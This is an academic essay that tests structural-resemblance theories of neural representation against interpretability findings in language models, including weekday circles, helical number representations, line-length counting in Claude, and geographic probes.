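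Sigmoid units, which the early networks used, don't allow this rescaling because their activity can't exceed 1. In the toy network for coloured patches, the first hidden unit had weighted sums of 2 for red, 1.2 for orange and −2 for green, which gave activities of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.12. Multiplying the sums by 10 makes the activities for red and orange both almost exactly 1, and the activity for green almost 0. No change in the outgoing weights can restore the old differences. Real neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so they can't always fire ten times as fast.

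We can change a sigmoid network's weights in some ways without changing its outputs. We can swap two hidden units along with all their connections. We can also reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, which turns an activity of 0.88 into 0.12, and then correct for this in the next layer. Neither change affects the distances between activity patterns. In a network with one hidden layer and no redundant units, these are the only changes that preserve the outputs exactly. We can also rescale a unit's activity and approximately preserve the outputs if its weighted sums stay close to zero, where the sigmoid curve is nearly straight.

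### Choosing a measure of distance

Even firing rates don't determine a single measure of distance. Suppose one pattern differs from the pattern for red by 30 spikes per second in each of two neurons, and another differs by 50 in the first neuron and not at all in the second. The straight-line distances are about 42 and 50, so the first pattern is closer to red. If we add up the differences instead, we get 60 and 50, and the second pattern is closer. We could also compare patterns by the angle between them, so that doubling every rate in a pattern would make no difference. All three measures summarise physical facts about the same neurons.

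Work on analog representation doesn't settle the choice. Maley points out that magnitudes have an order of their own, so a match between two orders isn't arbitrary. This applies to each unit separately. Multiplying a unit's activities by 10 preserves their order, and so preserves the match. But the patterns for red (0.88, 0.27) and orange (0.77, 0.45) have no such order, because red is higher on one unit and orange on the other. To say how far apart they are, we need to know how much a difference on one unit counts relative to a difference on the other, and the order within each unit doesn't determine that.

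O'Brien and Opie could respond by weighting each unit according to how strongly it affects the next layer. This would cancel the effect of the rescaling, since the outgoing weights shrink as the activities grow. But the relevant relation would then be partly causal, so it would no longer be purely structural by their own definition.

### Rotations and rescalings in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and parts of a transformer differ in which changes they allow. A transformer keeps one vector for each word or word fragment in its text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a common design, the layer first normalises each vector by dividing it by a measure of its length and then multiplying each coordinate by a fixed number called a gain.

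We can rotate or reflect the whole residual stream without changing the network's outputs if we move the normalisation gains into the weights that follow and adjust all the weights that read from or write to the stream. This works because rotations and reflections preserve every vector's length. They also preserve the distances between vectors. Enlarging all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change the outputs either, because the normalisation removes the factor. Stretching a single axis does change them, because it changes the lengths of different words' vectors by different factors, and no fixed adjustment to the weights can undo that.

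Inside the layers, we have much more freedom.

| What a researcher measures | Changes that preserve every output | Effect on the order of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotation, reflection, one common scale | None |
| Normalised vectors after the gains | A separate scale for each axis | Can reverse it |
| Hidden units that are rectified linear or gated | A separate scale for each unit | Can reverse it |
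| Queries and keys in an attention head | Stretching one and shrinking the other | Can reverse it |
| Values in an attention head | Any reversible linear change | Can reverse it |

Many recent language models use gated units, which pass one weighted sum through a curved activation function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. We can rescale the second sum and correct for this in the outgoing weights.

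An attention head compares words by giving each one a query vector and a key vector, then taking the dot product of one word's query with another's key. For the query (1, 1) and the key (2, 3), the result is 5. If we double the first number in every query and halve the first number in every key, the vectors become (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the result is still 5. But this change can reorder the distances between keys. If three words have the keys (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the first key is 4 away from the second and 3 away from the third. After the change, it is only 2 away from the second and still 3 away from the third, so its nearest neighbor is different. Many models encode a word's position in ways that rule out some of these changes, but they still allow others that reorder the distances.

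Mallory is right that an attention head makes a relation between activations usable, but that relation is the dot product between a query and a key, which stays the same under all these changes. The changes do alter the distances among the keys, so a researcher who measures those distances may be studying something the head never uses.

We could turn this into a rule and count only relations that are the same in every network with the same outputs. The rule wouldn't require the relations to be physical, and it would keep distances in the residual stream while excluding most of those inside the layers. But it would make content depend on the network's overall function. O'Brien and Opie want the vehicle's own properties to determine its content, so extending their theory to digital networks this way would mean giving up much of it.

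### Whether training settles the scale

O'Brien and Opie could reply more simply that the rescaled copy is only a possible network. We don't reject a paper map just because a stretched one with a corrected scale would guide travellers equally well. If training reliably produces one of the many equivalent networks, we can study the distances in that one.

Training often favours some scales over others. Many training programs penalise large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. Suppose the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to 4, as do the squares of its outgoing weights. If we multiply the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10, the totals become 400 and 0.04, so the penalty is about 50 times as large. The penalty is smallest when the two totals are equal, which picks out one scale for each unit. Without a penalty, plain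 gradient descent in small steps keeps the difference between the two totals nearly constant (if we include the bias with the incoming weights), so the final scale depends partly on the random starting weights.

This reply shows that the distances in a trained network needn't be arbitrary, but the penalty on squared weights has nothing to do with colours. A penalty on the weights' absolute values would generally produce different scales, and so different distances. If only one of these networks matched the colours, it would be hard to say that training had produced it because of the match.

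Townsend's colour networks can't settle this, because their hidden patterns lay in a bounded space with corners, which rules out large rescalings. A better test would train networks of rectified linear units on the same colours with different starting weights, penalties and training methods. If the distances kept matching the colours, the match wouldn't depend on one arbitrary choice. Researchers could also make many randomly rescaled copies of each trained network and check whether the original matches the colours better than the copies do. They should do the same with networks trained on shuffled labels. If those networks also match the colours better than their copies do, the advantage probably comes from the spectra or the penalty rather than from learning about colours.

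Further training could show whether the scale makes a difference to how the network behaves. When we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next step of plain gradient descent changes the incoming weights a tenth as much as before and the outgoing weights ten times as much. So the rescaled network will learn differently from the original, even though the two now give the same answers. If networks whose distances match the colours learned a new colour category faster than rescaled copies whose distances don't, O'Brien and Opie could connect the distances with what the network is disposed to do. The comparison would also need copies that were rescaled just as severely but still match the colours, because unbalanced weights may slow learning whatever the distances are.

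## Activation geometry in modern deep networks

Researchers have reported many ordered arrangements of vectors in the residual streams of large language models. Rotating the residual stream leaves the distances between its vectors unchanged, so these arrangements aren't a by-product of how the units are scaled. In the colour networks, each output unit received one pattern at a time, and nothing compared red with orange. A language model has more opportunity to use a resemblance between concepts, because it uses the same concepts in many tasks, some of which involve comparing or combining them.

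### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take up more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activation patterns by adding together a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at the part of each activation pattern that a group could rebuild. For one of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the rebuilt patterns for the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same arrangement for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

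To find out whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 29 and 143. They then edited the vector at the word for the starting day. They found two dimensions in which the days form a circle, moved the point for, say, Monday to Friday's position, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the model's scores towards the answer for Friday almost as much as replacing the whole vector with Friday's did.

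So later layers can identify the starting day from its position on the circle, but this doesn't show that they use the relations between positions. The intervention moved one day to another day's place without changing the circle, so later layers might treat the seven places as seven labels, as a colour network's output layer does. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

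A model that used the relations could count forward through the days of the week by rotating. Moving one day forward is a rotation of 360/7 degrees, or about 51, from any starting day, so a single rule would cover every question. There is good evidence that some models add numbers this way.

### Adding numbers by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two whole numbers below 100. In all three models, the activation patterns for the numbers roughly follow what they call a generalised helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* has the coordinates

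(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

On the circle with period 10, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 2, the angles for two odd numbers add up to a full turn, which is the position of the even numbers. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 43 degrees, in the region of 12. A network can compute the new position by multiplying and adding the old coordinates, because cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

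To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J sums with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix's version of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's whole vector. Using only the vector's nine leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the patterns vary most, raised it by 6.13. A polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

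These figures show that the helix is a good description of the vectors GPT-J uses for addition. The evidence for rotation comes from the end of the prompt, where a helix for the sum fits the activity at some layers better than 27 principal components do. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, however, the principal components restored the right answer better than the helix did, so the patterns for numbers probably have further structure.

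Here, angles match differences between numbers. The turn from 7 to 12 is the same as the turn from 20 to 25, since both pairs differ by 5. The domain is partly numbers and partly the way people write them. The circle with period 10 puts 7 and 17 at the same point because they end in the same digit, and the coordinate that grows steadily with the number separates them by size.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses these number circles for calendar questions. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 92% of questions about weekdays, 82% about months and 97% about hours. The researchers searched for the parts of the model's activity that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The model combines the starting month and the number to add in layer 18, at the last word of the question.

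They then copied activity between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the second month, because 14 minus 12 is 2. When they copied activity from "six months after August", the eighth month, into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with an extra hundred are counted, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of these cases, and it never gave a month. The model therefore works out a number first and then converts it into a month. When it got a question like "twenty months after October" wrong, it had often reached the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it.

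In layer 18, the same 28 hidden units do most of the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other hidden units in that layer cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 units belongs to a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10, but none of these circles has a period of 7 or 12.

This model does have a weekday circle, at the word for the starting day. At the end of the question, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has found the sum. This qualifies the claim by Engels and colleagues that models solve these problems with the weekday and month circles, although they tested Llama 3 rather than 3.1. Both sets of interventions make sense if the models use the weekday circle to identify the starting day and the number circles to count.

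There is better evidence that the number circles meet Shea's standard than that the weekday circle does. The 28 units respond to angles on the number circles in the same way whether the numbers stand for months or hours, and the model gets the right answer because adding angles matches adding numbers. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving activity to new positions on the number circles, although they had to make the change ten times as large as the original activity. There is no comparable evidence that Llama 3.1 uses the distances between weekdays to count forward.

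### The gaps between the days

The points between the days on the circle might also represent something. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation pattern slightly from Monday towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the circle represents continuous time.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, further supported a continuous view. In a task with days of the week as answers, they drew a smooth curve through the average activity pattern for each day at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities, which also have an order, since a model that answers "Friday" gives some of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. When they moved the activity along the first curve from Tuesday to Friday, the answers passed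 through Wednesday and Thursday, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

They also compared distances along the two curves. The table includes their tasks on letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

| Correlation with distances along the output curve | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
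| Straight-line distances between activation patterns | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The agreement in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because a shared order produces most of it. Suppose two curves pass through the same four items in the same order, with gaps of 1, 1 and 1 on one curve and 1, 2 and 1 on the other. The distances along the curves still correlate at 0.94, although one gap has doubled. With more items, a shared order produces even more agreement. The bottom row uses the kind of distance that Laakso and Cottrell used, and it shows a weak match for ages. In both rows, the domain is the model's own answers rather than the week or the alphabet.

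Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the continuous view directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activity steadily round the weekday circle at layer 2, the model's later activity and output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They think the smooth changes at layer 28 occurred because so few layers remain there to alter the activity before it becomes an answer.

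The researchers also tested whether the points between days represent anything. Clock times shifted the pattern for a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. The researchers then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the pattern for Wednesday halfway to the next day. This changed the time that the model predicted by about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

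Sentences that suggested two days equally didn't fill the gaps around the circle either. They produced patterns closer to its centre, but still roughly in line with one day or the other.

These results suggest seven clusters arranged in a circle, which fits Shea's earlier theory. A cluster can represent Monday while the space next to it represents nothing. O'Brien and Opie can answer that the order of the clusters still matches the order of the week, just as a map of seven towns can match their layout without representing the fields between them. Gupta and colleagues also warn that part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and that days are already separate items. They leave colours, which shade into one another, for later work.

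### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest case of a useful arrangement comes from predicting where a line of text will end. Language models have to do this because much of their training text has lines of a fixed width. Their only input is a number for each word or word fragment, so they can't see the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

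The researchers averaged the model's activity after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Neighbouring counts have similar patterns, but as the difference between two counts grows, their patterns become less similar until they point in partly opposite directions, and then become more similar again. Straight-line distance between patterns therefore matches the difference between counts only over short ranges. The researchers show that similarity rises and falls in this way when many ordered points have to fit into a few dimensions while staying distinguishable.

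The model also stores the width of the earlier lines as a position on a curve, and some attention heads compare this width with the character count. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are arcs of a circle on which each character takes up 2 degrees. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If a head rotates every count by 10 degrees before comparing it with the width, these two line up, and the head responds most strongly when 5 characters remain. The same rotation lines up a count of 75 with a width of 80, so it works for every width.

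This wouldn't work if the model stored each number as a length along a single direction. The comparison would then multiply the two numbers, so a count of 45 would give 2,250 with a width of 50 but 4,500 with a width of 100, although the second line is less than half full. Simple arcs also make the head's response too broad. Five characters earlier, at a count of 40, it is still cos 10°, or 98% of its maximum. The additional bends in the real curves make the response sharper, and several heads with different turns together measure how much room remains.

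Gurnee and colleagues found this turn in the weights of the attention heads. Before the turn, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, so they are far from parallel. After it, each count's vector lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly greater width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the vectors showed almost no such pattern.

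Removing the dimensions that carry the count made the model's predictions much worse where a new line should begin, and had little effect elsewhere. In one passage, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the pattern for this count with the average pattern for a different count changed how likely the model was to start a new line.

This comes close to meeting all of Shea's conditions. The order of the vectors matches the order of the counts, the heads respond to how a count's vector lies relative to a width's, and this helps explain why the model breaks lines in the right places. The interventions alone wouldn't establish this, since they move a count along the curve without changing the curve, as the intervention on weekdays did, but the weights provide the missing evidence. An even stronger test would distort the curve by different amounts and check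 whether the model's line breaks get worse in proportion.

The case also avoids Williams's question of whether a text-only model can represent anything beyond words, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about text.

### Maps of places

Some of the best-known examples offer less support for structural resemblance than they seem to. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity at the end of each name, to predict latitude and longitude. For places outside the probe's training set, predictions from the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates and, when plotted, form a recognisable map of the world. For places within New York City, predictions accounted for only 36% of the variation.

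A probe like this can produce a map even if the model doesn't contain one. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions, one each for being in Spain, France and Poland. Every Spanish town has the pattern (1, 0, 0), every French town (0, 1, 0) and every Polish town (0, 0, 1). The patterns for any two towns in different countries are √2 apart, however far apart the countries are. But a probe with the weights 40, 46 and 52 will give each town roughly the right latitude. These weights are the approximate latitudes of the three countries, which the probe learned from the researcher's coordinates.

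Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. To test it, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. For the largest model, the probe's average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and note that a hierarchy of regions could produce a similar result.

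Place names also contain a good deal of information about the places. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with predictions made from spelling alone. For the world and for the United States, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the probes' scores. The probes recover 63% to 77% of what spelling doesn't explain, so most of the rest reflects knowledge that isn't in the names.

A linear probe can predict character counts from Claude's activity, accounting for 98.5% of the variation, even though the counts lie on a twisting curve. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the arrangement it reads.

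Probing also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. They looked for individual units that respond to place or time and used basic interventions to check that the model uses them, but this is evidence about single units rather than about distances between places. Yida Chen and colleagues came closer to testing those distances in an experiment, discussed by Williams, that moved the activation patterns for cities.

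### Many features in one space

The colour networks had a few hidden units and one task, whereas the Llama-2 models have between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions at each layer and use them to represent whatever the text involves. Engels and colleagues propose that each activation pattern is the sum of a few features from a very large set, and that each feature has its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The set can contain many more features than the layer has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

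Distances in the full activation space combine differences in all the active features. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, and a third coordinate is 0 in news reports and 5 in recipes. Monday and Tuesday in two news reports are 0.87 apart, while Monday in a news report and Monday in a recipe are 5 apart. Distances in the full space therefore mostly reflect the kind of text, and they match the structure of the week only if we ignore the third coordinate.

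Real text behaves much like this. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of short passages from the web, each ending in the name of a day. Even within the plane of the weekday circle, the patterns for any one day were scattered over about 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the gap of 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they replaced the final day in each passage with each of the other six in turn and subtracted the average of the seven patterns, the scatter fell to 0.23. Context therefore moves all seven days together and largely preserves their arrangement, so the resemblance holds within each context even though it is hard to see across contexts.

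Researchers have a lot of freedom when they choose a subspace. Seven vectors in 4,096 dimensions will almost always be independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Some linear probe will then arrange them in any way we like, such as with the days in alphabetical order around a circle. Researchers limit this freedom by keeping only a few principal components before fitting a circle. Engels and colleagues kept five. Gupta and colleagues checked the order of the days without choosing a plane, so the choice of plane didn't create the order they found. They used all the dimensions to find the shortest closed route through the average patterns. It passed through the days in calendar order, which only one of the 360 possible routes does.

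Principal components can also mislead because a feature's share of the variation needn't reflect its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features equally well. Features that were simpler or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variation in the activation patterns. A researcher who compares overall distances will mostly compare these features, and may miss others that matter just as much to the output.

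Dujmović and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which two networks respond to different features of the same images but still have similar distances between their activations. This can happen if the features vary together across those images. A close match between a network and a domain can be doubted for the same reason. For example, place names from one country tend to be alike in spelling as well as close on the map, so distances that follow spelling will partly follow geography.

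Networks may also succeed without an orderly internal structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by ordinary gradient descent. The evolved networks had orderly internal parts that corresponded to regular features of the picture. The trained networks tended to split a single regularity across several disconnected parts and to mix together features that should vary separately. Kumar and colleagues call this fractured entangled representation and suspect that large models have it too.

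The adding units in Llama 3.1 count against the strongest form of this suspicion, since the model doesn't learn separate ways of adding for months and hours. But Feucht and colleagues also found that the model fails at explicit arithmetic with remainders. It can say what day comes three days after Friday, but it fails when the same sum is written as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. Fractured representation would lead us to expect this kind of gap.

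O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only some relations to match, so a match inside a selected subspace counts as a resemblance. But the more freedom a researcher has to select the subspace, the easier it is to find a match, which strengthens the objection that resemblance is too common. The best way to limit this freedom is to look at which parts of the activation space the network uses. The boundary-finding heads in Claude pick out particular dimensions of the count and width vectors, and the 28 units in Llama write to particular circles. A researcher who starts from the network's weights doesn't have to guess which subspace matters, but this approach selects resemblances by their use, as Shea would.

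### Word statistics as a rival domain

Language models learn from text, so their arrangements might mirror how people use words rather than the things the words stand for. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how far word counts alone can go. They studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word based only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Each pair of words *i* and *j* has the score

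*M*ᵢⱼ = 2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)/(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of the words separately. If two words appear together as often as chance would predict, the score is 0. If they appear together 1.5 times as often, it is 0.4. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors equals their score, as long as the scores satisfy a mathematical condition that the example below meets.

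Suppose the names of the four seasons score 1 with themselves, 0.4 with neighbouring seasons and 0.2 with the opposite one, and these scores are the dot products of their vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their dot products with themselves, minus twice their dot product with each other. For spring and summer this is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, so they are about 1.10 apart. For spring and autumn it is 1.6, so they are about 1.26 apart. The two leading principal components put the seasons at the corners of a square in calendar order, and that order comes only from the counts.

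Karkada and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the score depends only on how far apart two items are on a cycle. They find that scores for months in Wikipedia roughly follow this rule, and that months form similar circles in word embeddings and in a large language model. The same approach explains why models' vectors for historical years lie along a curve. It also reproduces the broad geographical patterns in models' vectors for American states, so a map-like arrangement of places requires little more than counts of word pairs.

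In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using small networks that compress lists of the words in internet texts. The networks' representations of words that tend to occur together formed clusters and circles like those in language models. These shapes were more common when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the penalty can favour an orderly arrangement as well as a particular scale.

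These findings are compatible with models representing the world as well as word statistics. The statistics have their shape because people write about skiing in winter and beaches in summer. In one test, Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts for every pair of months, and the embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order, leaving aside "May". Other seasonal words were enough to restore the order because the real year influences so much of what people write.

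So the year, the text and the model's activity all share a structure, and we can't tell from resemblance alone whether the model represents the year or the text. Williams's test requires cases where the year and the text differ.

The word "May" is also a common verb, so its overall statistics are a poor guide to its place in the calendar. In a language model, when the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones. The model therefore goes beyond simple counts of word pairs. It may still be relying on subtler patterns in text, because people write differently about the month and the verb, and a model could detect that difference from text alone.

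### Several kinds of vehicle in one network

If these cases have different answers, it may be a mistake to assume that a language model represents in only one way. Mallory argues that a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats. He compares such a network to a natural language, in which names refer to objects, sentences have truth conditions, and other devices mark whether a speaker is asking or asserting.

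Mallory calls some of a model's representations purely nominal. Many models, for example, begin by replacing each word or word fragment with a number from a list. These numbers work like arbitrary labels, since two words with neighbouring numbers needn't have anything in common. Other representations are directions in activation space, or relations that attention heads compute between activations. Mallory also thinks we should distinguish what a network's weights represent from what its temporary activity represents. O'Brien and Opie already make this distinction, but they explain both kinds of representation by resemblance.

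His distinction between analog and structural representation fits the examples well. The weekday circle in GPT-2 has an analog format because its order matches the order of the week, but GPT-2 can't use it to count days. The character counts in Claude also represent structurally, because attention heads compare them with line widths. On his account, the format depends on which dimensions the network's operations respond to, so one set of vehicles could have two formats if two heads read different dimensions of the same curve.

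An analog format can help even when nothing uses it. Mallory mentions that if similar vehicles have similar contents, a small disturbance causes only a small error. Network K's colours had this advantage because a disturbed red pattern was likely to become orange rather than green. O'Brien and Opie could therefore say that distances matter even where nothing compares them, although this explains how much harm errors do rather than how the network gets its answers right.

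O'Brien and Opie pair vehicles and objects one-to-one. Mallory also used to require each vehicle to match a different item, but after Maley's criticism he accepts that several vehicles may match the same one. In a language model, "Monday" produces a different pattern in every sentence, and a one-to-one pairing would allow only one of these patterns to stand for the day. If O'Brien and Opie let all the patterns pair with Monday, they can keep the differences between contexts out of what the patterns represent about the week. But they would then need a further argument to say that every difference between two patterns is a difference in content, the claim that distinguished their account of the red cluster from Shea's.
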